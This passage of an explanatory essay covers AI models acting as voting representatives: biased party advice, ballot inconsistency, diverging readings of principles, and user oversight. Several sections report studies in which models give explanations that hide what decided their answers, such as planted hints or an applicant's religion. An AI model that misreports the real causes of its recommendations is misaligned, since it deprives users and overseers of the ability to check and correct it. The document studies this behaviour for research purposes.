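Atkinson and Saproza offer several explanations. Gemini's training text may contain more about the AfD than about smaller parties. Gemini may also place the parties differently from the experts. If it rates the CDU/CSU as softer on immigration than the experts do, it will recommend the AfD to more opponents of immigration. Atkinson and Saproza also cite earlier research in which chatbots had trouble stating German parties' positions correctly.

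Alternatively, Gemini may not be reasoning by distance. Political scientists distinguish *proximity* voting, in which people prefer the nearest party, from *directional* voting, in which they prefer a party that pushes hard towards their side. Suppose a voter is at 8 on the immigration scale, slightly on the restrictive side of the midpoint of 6. A moderate party is also at 8 and a radical one is at 11. The moderate party wins under a proximity rule because it is 0 points from the voter, while the radical party is 3 points away. A directional rule multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint by the party's, so the radical party wins with a score of 2 × 5 = 10, against 2 × 2 = 4 for the moderate party.

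The weighted sum for the housing bond is directional too, because a measure scores higher the further it moves policy in the direction the voter favours. Even if she wants only slightly lower taxes, the largest tax cut on offer scores highest. For a voter with a particular level in mind, the representative should compare how close policy would be to that level if the measure passed and if it failed.

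Directional reasoning would explain why moderate conservatives were sent to the AfD. But it should also have sent moderate left-wing voters to Die Linke, and Gemini did the opposite, so it can be only part of the answer. To test the explanation about party positions, the researchers could ask Gemini to place each party on the three scales, and then apply the distance rule to those placements themselves. If the AfD's surplus disappeared, Gemini's idea of where the parties stand would be the likely cause.

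### Whether distance should be the standard

The researchers scored each recommendation by its distance from the voter. The distance rule always picks the party with the smallest distance, so no other method could score better. Their finding that Gemini's advice was suboptimal for 32% of people therefore means only that it differed from the rule's.

The rule also covers only taxes, immigration and climate. Two people can give the same answers on all three but disagree about defence, or one of them may blame the FDP for its part in the last government. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge this and treat their measure as a first test.

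Gemini's apparent preference for the AfD might also have been smaller or larger under a different rule, such as one based on squared differences, which Smartvote uses. Gemini's 29% for the AfD is about 53% more than the rule's 19%. In the Swiss simulations, changing the matching method alone could shift a party's recommendations by more than that.

The rules also don't match voters' stated preferences especially well. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* compared seven of them on the Swiss data and found that the top recommendation belonged to the voter's preferred party in only 29% to 42% of cases. The Wahl-O-Mat's rule had the highest rate, at 41.8%, and StemWijzer's reached 35.7%. A low figure doesn't prove that the advice was bad, because Switzerland has many parties and some voters may use such sites because they don't know which one suits them.

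The distance rule has the advantage that anyone can check it. It always matches the same answers to the same party, and a critic can see which assumption to dispute. This makes it useful for flagging recommendations that may be wrong. Gemini's departures from the rule were large and one-sided, and nobody can explain them. That is a reason not to rely on Gemini's advice, even if the rule is wrong about many individuals. To find out which was right, researchers could take the people about whom Gemini and the rule disagreed, show them both parties' proposals, and ask which party represents them better.

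### Ballots with many options

A yes/no vote depends only on the sign of the weighted sum. If a city asks residents to choose among ten projects, the representative must also rank the scores, which means deciding the order of 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2). Errors too small to turn a yes into a no can easily reverse the order of two projects that score 0.42 and 0.40.

In *Generative AI voting* (EPJ Data Science, 2026), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras had AI models imitate more than 50,000 voters in 363 elections. The elections were based on US national elections from 2012 to 2020 and on a residents' vote in the Swiss city of Aarau on how to spend part of the public budget. The models received descriptions of real people, including their demographics, political interests and, for Aarau, the kinds of project they favoured. The researchers then checked how often the model's ballot ranked pairs of options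 in the same order as the person's own ballot.

| Vote | Average match with the person's own ballot |
|---|---|
| US elections, two options | 84.5% |
| Aarau, hypothetical vote in a survey | 28.0% |
| Aarau, actual vote | 5.7% |

The number of options doesn't fully explain this collapse. American party loyalties are easier to predict than opinions about a playground, and the models had different information about the two groups. A conventional statistical model trained on the same traits did only slightly better, so the descriptions probably didn't contain enough information to predict which projects people would choose. The language models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, are also far weaker than today's.

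Majumdar and colleagues ran a fairer test of ballot format by keeping the voters and projects the same. They compared ballots on which voters picked one project, approved several, or divided points among them. People were 97.1% consistent from one format to another, while four of the language models scored between 71% and 76%. A model might approve the park on one ballot, then give most of its points to a bus stop it had not approved. Llama 3 8B was the most consistent of the four, but partly because it kept choosing from the same few projects. *LLM Voting*, an earlier paper by Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, also found that the voting method and the order of the options changed the choices made by GPT-4 and Llama 2.

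In Aarau, these errors affected the list of winning projects less than the individual ballots. The list matched the real one most closely under proportional counting methods, with an average consistency of 69.9%. These methods spread the budget across voters with different tastes.

A representative could score the projects once and derive every type of ballot from those scores. That would make its ballots consistent, though not necessarily correct.

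### One principle, several verdicts

To use the weighted sum, the representative has to know what each value means. Suppose the housing voter's profile includes "I oppose new taxes". Read literally, this doesn't apply to the bond, which would raise an existing property tax, so the tax term drops out, the score is +1.2, and the recommendation is yes. Read more broadly, it covers any increase in what she pays, so the score is −0.4 and the recommendation is no. She might also have meant that she opposes new taxes until the city stops wasting the old ones, in which case her vote depends on whether the bond comes with outside audits. All three readings are reasonable, and even a perfect understanding of the bond wouldn't be enough to determine which one she meant.

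*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models disagree about written principles. Five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules from a constitution that Anthropic had written for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, this happened in more than 85%. One of the two required a reply to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other required it to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment.

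These figures make the disagreement sound greater than it was, because a single dissenter among five models is enough to break a consensus. If each model independently gave an unusual verdict with probability $p$, they would fail to agree with probability

$$1-(1-p)^5-p^5$$

This reaches 50% when each model departs from the usual verdict only 13% of the time. It reaches 85% when each departs about 32% of the time, which is a high rate for a principle that is supposed to settle the matter.

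The models disagreed partly because some interpreted rules more broadly than others. When a narrow and a broad reading of a rule led to opposite verdicts, all five models tended towards the broad one, but to different degrees, and for some rules the tendency was reversed. Two representatives with the same profile could therefore vote differently because they run on different models.

He and colleagues tried two remedies, both borrowed from law. One was to tell all the models how to read a rule, for example by sticking to its words or following its purpose. On the five rules that had divided the models most, disagreement was usually highest when they received no instruction. But the best instruction varied from rule to rule, and some hardly helped.

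The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. For this test, one model judged each conversation under 12 methods of interpretation, and another model reworded five rules to bring the verdicts closer together. Average disagreement, measured on a scale from 0 (all verdicts agree) to 1 (an even split), was between 0.27 and 0.41 before the rewording and fell below 0.1 for every rule.

However, rewording can change what a rule requires. One rule originally required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version only forbids replies that promote or condone them, so a reply that never mentions the subject now complies. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But they hadn't written the original rule, and He and colleagues warn that consistent verdicts may still not match what the rule's author intended.

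A representative can ask the voter what she meant by a principle in her personal profile. If the principle were reworded as "I oppose creating any tax that doesn't exist today", every model would probably read it the same way, but they might all recommend a bond she would reject. The representative should instead ask her about cases where the possible readings lead to different votes. It could describe two ways to pay for the same flats, one that adds $120 a year to her existing property tax and one that creates a new $120 charge. If she rejects both, she probably opposes any tax increase. If she rejects only the new charge, the literal reading was right. If she asks who will check the spending, the representative learns of a condition her principle left out.

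## The stated reasons, and whether the person can check and correct them

The representative gives the housing voter reasons for its recommendation. She can use them to look for mistakes, but only if they describe what actually produced the recommendation.

### Right votes with bad reasons, and the reverse

A recommendation can match a person's vote but rest on a reason she rejects. Suppose she plans to vote no on a bond measure because of the property tax. Her representative also recommends voting no, but only because it wrongly assumes she doesn't want new buildings near her home. The agreement rate counts this as a success. If the next measure lets builders put up flats at no public cost, the same assumption will lead the representative to recommend no again, although she would vote yes.

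If the representative tells the voter its real reason, she can correct that reason after the first vote. If it tells her instead that the bond would raise her taxes, which is true but isn't its real reason, she sees nothing to correct until it gets the second vote wrong.

A persuasive reason can also accompany a wrong recommendation. An AI representative might tell a voter to support a bond because "the bond pays for 500 flats and costs the average household $120 a year, well under your limit of $200." All of that may be true. But if her home is worth twice the average, she would pay $240, which is over her limit, so the recommendation should be no. The reason is convincing because it starts from her values and limit, and nothing in it shows that the average doesn't apply to her.

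### Changing one detail

To test whether a stated reason is faithful, researchers ask a model the same question twice and change one detail. If the answer changes, the detail probably made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The detail can be something that ought to matter, such as the size of a tax, or something that ought not to, such as the voter's sex. The usual score is

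$$F=\frac{\text{changed answers whose explanation mentions the detail}}{\text{all changed answers}}$$

For example, a researcher could take 200 voters' profiles and change only the party that sponsors the bond. If 30 recommendations change and six of those 30 explanations mention the party, $F$ is 6/30, or 20%.

An accurate explanation includes only causes that affected the answer. Some answers change by chance, so to test an explanation the researcher also has to repeat the question with nothing changed. When Atkinson and Saproza did this with Gemini, it named a different party for 15% of their German voters.

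The test also works in reverse. If the AI explains a recommended yes vote with "you want more housing", the researcher deletes that wish from the profile and asks again. If the recommendation is still yes, it didn't depend on that wish alone. This doesn't prove the explanation false, because the voter may have two reasons that are each sufficient, such as housing and construction jobs. Deleting each reason separately, and then both together, would show whether they do.

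Turpin and colleagues started this line of research on chatbots in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which studied the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading cues to the prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

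Turpin and colleagues also used questions that invite social stereotypes. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) builds on these with questions in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates. Each question included weak evidence about both people, so the model could cite a respectable reason even if a stereotype had decided its answer. The method compares the factors that the explanation implies were important with those that changed the answer. A model could also cite respectable reasons that didn't decide its recommendation on a ballot measure, since almost any bond has respectable arguments on both sides.

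### Results for reasoning models

Newer "reasoning models" learn to write long chains of thought, but these can omit what changed the model's answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two such models by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The explanations that omitted the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a person can't judge from its length whether an explanation is faithful.

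Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. The five hints that used words were influential 10,276 times.

Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning had relied on the hint and acknowledged it. In a second method, Young counted any mention of the hint's key terms and sent only the remaining cases to three other models.

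| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
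| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By Claude's judgement, individual models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size made little difference. The rates also depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on Young's test, almost twice its earlier result, probably in part because the hints were more explicit. For the professor's opinion, the two methods differ by 43 points because a response can mention the professor without stating that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

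The two hints with the lowest rates by Claude's judgement most resemble what an AI representative encounters. A chatbot with memory can draw on its own earlier answers, and Atkinson and Saproza expect previous conversations to influence the advice ordinary users get. The professor hint resembles an endorsement, like the supposed investor support that changed the vote of Hall's ISS adviser.

Most users read only the final answer, where the hints were mentioned far less often. A simple keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the visible answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in 93% of its chains of thought and never in its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar split across 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the answer: the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, only in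 the answer in 0.5% and nowhere in 11.8%.

The evidence does not fully support Young's conclusion that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement. The prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so some may have written too little visible text to mention anything else. A voter who asks for reasons might get a fuller account. But if her representative hides its chain of thought, she can't read the text where she would be most likely to find the real cause of its recommendation.

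Researchers also disagree about what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. No explanation lists every influence, and one that leaves something out may still describe steps that the model needed. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young also summarises, tested directly whether models needed their reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. But an omission matters to the voter even if the rest of the explanation is accurate, because she can't object to an influence she never hears about.

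### One sentence about religion

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences already present in ordinary decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions, rather than artificial planted hints. Their program has one model suggest details that might matter, then creates pairs of applications that differ in only one of those details. It flags a detail if changing it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the explanations cite it in no more than 30% of the changed cases.

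Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another with identical finances that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio in both explanations, but treated it as a decisive problem in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases in which the decision changed.

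That last figure probably looks worse than it is, because some decisions would have changed by chance. The significance level that Arcuschin and colleagues report implies about 350 changed decisions, roughly 220 in favour of minority religions and 130 against. If the 130 were random, a similar number of the 220 would be too, which leaves about 90 that religion explains. Claude mentioned religion in 12.4% of the changed decisions, or about 43. Even if all 43 were among those 90, Claude would have left out the deciding factor in more than half of the 90.

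The choice of model also affects how often the stated reasons mention religion or race. The other six models cited religion too often for the program to flag it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, though Grok sometimes brings up such details only to call them irrelevant. The program can also miss biases, and it found 85% of those that the researchers gave a model and told it to hide.

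### Nobody has tested voting advice this way

No published test of this kind seems to cover voting recommendations, so these results apply to AI representatives only by analogy. Some research comes close. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares models' reasoning about Romanian bills with the official reasons for those bills, and finds that invented content is a greater risk than a stable political leaning. This comparison tests whether the reasons are accurate, but not whether they produced the model's verdict. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) changes parts of a prompt to find which of its words give a generated news article a political slant, but it doesn't examine stated reasons. Atkinson and Saproza didn't test Gemini's reasons for recommending the AfD so often.

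The analogy could fail in either direction. A representative is instructed to use the profile, so it may cite the profile more readily than a model cites a suspicious hint. But the most worrying influence is the model default, which a researcher can't remove by deleting a sentence from the prompt.

A researcher could look for undisclosed guesses by giving the same profile to two models with opposite defaults, such as the versions of GPT and Grok in the Convovo test. Where their recommendations differ, at least one model has relied on something other than the voter's statements, or the two have interpreted those statements or the proposal differently. The researcher could then count how often the explanations mention a guess.

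The voter can run a small version of the test herself. She deletes the remark about housing, asks again in a new conversation, and repeats each version a few times in case the answer varies by chance.

Developers can also make part of the explanation faithful by design. Young mentions a method by Lyu and colleagues that translates a question into program code and runs it, so the steps shown are the ones that produced the answer. The weighted sum for the housing bond works the same way if an ordinary program does the arithmetic. The voter can then trust that a weight of 5 for housing led to the yes recommendation, but the model's explanation of why it chose 5 could still be unfaithful.

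### Do reasons expose errors or win people over?

Reasons may help a voter tell good recommendations from bad ones, or they may make her accept more of both. The table uses invented numbers to show the difference. It assumes that 80% of recommendations match what she would decide after studying the measure, and that she votes the opposite way whenever she rejects one.

| What she sees | Right recommendations she accepts | Wrong recommendations she accepts | Votes that match her considered view |
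|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Reasons that only persuade | 95% | 95% | 77% |
| Reasons that expose errors | 95% | 50% | 86% |

Merely persuasive reasons improve her votes overall because most of the recommendations were right. But she now catches only one error in 20, down from one in five. An experiment that reported only the last column would make persuasion look like a benefit, so it needs to report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

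No experiment of this kind on voting recommendations seems to exist. The closest studies measure whether talking to a chatbot changes political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people rated their attitude to an issue from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model or reading a message it had written. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok argue against raising the minimum wage to $15 or for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition. Control groups watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page.

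These designs can detect persuasion, but the chatbots had instructions to argue for one side, whereas a representative is supposed to argue for whatever its principal would choose. The studies also have no record of what each person would have decided after careful study, so they can't distinguish people the chatbot misled from people who learned something. To tell them apart, researchers could record participants' considered votes on several measures, wait until the participants had forgotten the details, and then show them recommendations, some deliberately wrong, with and without fluent reasons.

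It may help if a representative warns the voter that its reasons could leave out what decided the recommendation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants read a short general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their views. In one experiment, a third group also learned the model's specific motives. As the title indicates, the warning offered some protection. But a general warning might also make the voter reject good advice, so it would need the same two measurements.

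### What 746 people thought of their representatives

People can also inspect what a representative did for them and judge whether it did well. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to do this in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they had recorded their hypotheses in advance. The participants helped to divide a budget among four priorities on topics such as AI and privacy. Each person went through three processes in random order:

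- In direct discussion, the participant debated the budget with four AI agents playing invented people.
- With "pluralistic agents", an AI representative interviewed the participant briefly and then took their place in the debate.
- In the single-AI process, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget on its own, without a debate.

On a final scale from 1 to 10, direct discussion averaged 7.6, representatives 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The paper's main result is that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The table shows the same share for every measure, calculated from the paper's rounded effects in standard deviations.

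| Measure | Representatives above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Final comparison of all three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |

The published 68% comes from the most favourable of the three satisfaction measures. The fairness result is stronger, because representatives and direct discussion didn't differ significantly.

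Participants generally agreed that their representative had stated their opinions accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. This result is encouraging, but the task was easier than predicting a vote on an unfamiliar measure, because the representative asked about the same budget it would debate, and its interview prompt included the participant's answers to an earlier survey that asked how they would divide the money. The representative was also instructed never to attribute to the participant a view they hadn't expressed. It was allowed to change the position it argued for if the debate undermined the participant's reasons, which is part of a trustee's role.

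Seeing one's own views in a result is also weak evidence of having been represented. In an earlier trial with invented people, Anthis and colleagues had groups of agents write rules for AI systems. The invented people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of policies from groups they had no part in.

A representative can state someone's views accurately and still argue badly for them. One participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". Participants with less cooperative agents had a stronger preference for being represented over taking part themselves. In another experiment with invented people, all represented by Gemini models, the final budget was 6.2 percentage points closer to a person's wishes than budgets from groups that didn't include that person. Telling the representative to state the person's preferred percentages brought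 the budget 2.5 points closer than telling it not to give numbers. A person who checks only whether the representative quoted her correctly would not notice that it had argued badly for her. She can still read what it said, unlike the Stanford student whose agent voted against her views without giving a reason.

### Eight people out of 91

Perhaps few people bother to check what their representatives write. *Habermolt* describes a platform where representatives write opinions for users in online debates. Users can edit almost everything, including the representative's memory, its opinions and its rankings of other proposals. By May 2026, 91 users had submitted an opinion through a representative hosted by the platform, and only eight of them had ever revised one.

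This could mean that the opinions were accurate, but the error rate would have to be very low. There were about 15 opinions per representative. If every user had that many and errors were independent, only about one opinion in 160 could be wrong for as few as eight of 91 users to have something to correct. No representative in any of the studies so far has been nearly that accurate. Most users probably didn't look, or didn't care enough to make a change.

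There are signs that the opinions needed checking. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, with 1 meaning practically identical. Opinions that representatives wrote without consulting their users averaged 0.745, while those based on an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written without consulting the user began with the same four words. Users with longer profiles didn't get more distinctive opinions. This suggests that the model default was replacing what the representatives knew about their users. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who chose to be interviewed may have had more distinctive views.

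To bring users back, the platform sends a weekly email about the action most likely to have misrepresented them. A language model picks the action by comparing each one with the representative's stored memory. This comparison can catch an opinion that contradicts the memory, but not an omission from the memory.

When a user makes a correction, the platform can't tell whether the representative misunderstood her or she changed her mind. The researchers suggest asking her, because only a misunderstanding means that earlier opinions were wrong too. Correcting the memory also changes only future opinions, so the user has to find and fix each past one herself, which takes longer the more the representative has done for her. The researchers propose dividing the memory into separate entries, each linked to the opinions it influenced.

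Low and Duys, two of Habermolt's creators, write in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (July 2026) that they first treated revision as an afterthought but came to see it as deserving the most attention. They argue that users rarely revise because people won't check a representative when nothing depends on the outcome. Users might be more careful about a vote that could raise their taxes. But Habermolt recalculates a debate's result whenever somebody edits an opinion, whereas a correction made after an election can't change the result. A representative that casts votes would therefore have to get the attention of the person it represents before the election.

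### The objection from frozen preferences

Even if a representative gives honest reasons and accepts every correction, it still works from what the person has said so far. Lazar and Manuali (2024) object to this on principle in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They assume for the sake of argument that AI representatives work well, and grant that such systems could reflect people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do.

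Lazar and Manuali first object that these projects treat preferences as static. The Brazilian study, one of their main examples, predicts choices from data collected at one time. A person who has since changed her mind is still represented by her old opinions. They accept that a system could solve this by consulting her repeatedly.

Their second objection, which is harder to answer, is that people also change their minds by dealing with others who disagree, and a voter who sends a representative in her place loses that opportunity. Suppose the housing voter goes to a public meeting and hears a pensioner explain that he can't afford the new tax. She may still support the bond but now want an exemption for people like him. He may find it easier to accept defeat after someone has listened to him. Lazar and Manuali consider this exchange valuable even if it doesn't improve the decision. They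 add that nobody develops civic habits by delegating politics, and that debates among AI agents may lack the variety of knowledge and new ideas that people bring.

Low and Duys reply that the alternative is often no participation at all. A tenants' committee may decide on a rent increase with most tenants absent, and a representative could at least present their views. The tenants could then revise those views as they change. But Low and Duys concede that much of deliberation's value lies in the process, and that people's skills could decay if they always send a representative.

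Revision answers the first objection only if people use it, and more than nine in ten people on Habermolt didn't. The argument that representatives widen participation is stronger, but it depends on who uses them. If 30 of 1,000 tenants attended meetings before, and representatives now speak for 600 of the others, more people have a say and no discussion is lost. If 20 of the 30 also stop attending because a representative can go for them, the committee loses most of the discussion that Lazar and Manuali want to protect. No study here measured whether people stop attending for this reason.

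The objection is also weaker for a ballot than for a meeting. A voter who asks a chatbot instead of her neighbours gives up some discussion, but one who would otherwise have filled in her ballot alone, following her party, does not. She may even think harder about the measure if the chatbot's reasons annoy her.

The experiment by Anthis and colleagues offers limited evidence on whether delegation keeps people from changing their minds. Participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after being represented, a small but statistically significant difference. Some of the change in both cases may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely divide a budget exactly the same way twice.

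Participants' preference for speaking for themselves fits Lazar and Manuali's view better. How accurately they thought the representative had spoken for them explained almost none of this preference, so they seem to have valued taking part for some reason besides accurate representation. Yet when the researchers asked them to compare representatives with a discussion among humans, they split evenly. Lazar and Manuali could reply that participants had only imagined such a discussion, since they debated only with AI agents in the experiment.
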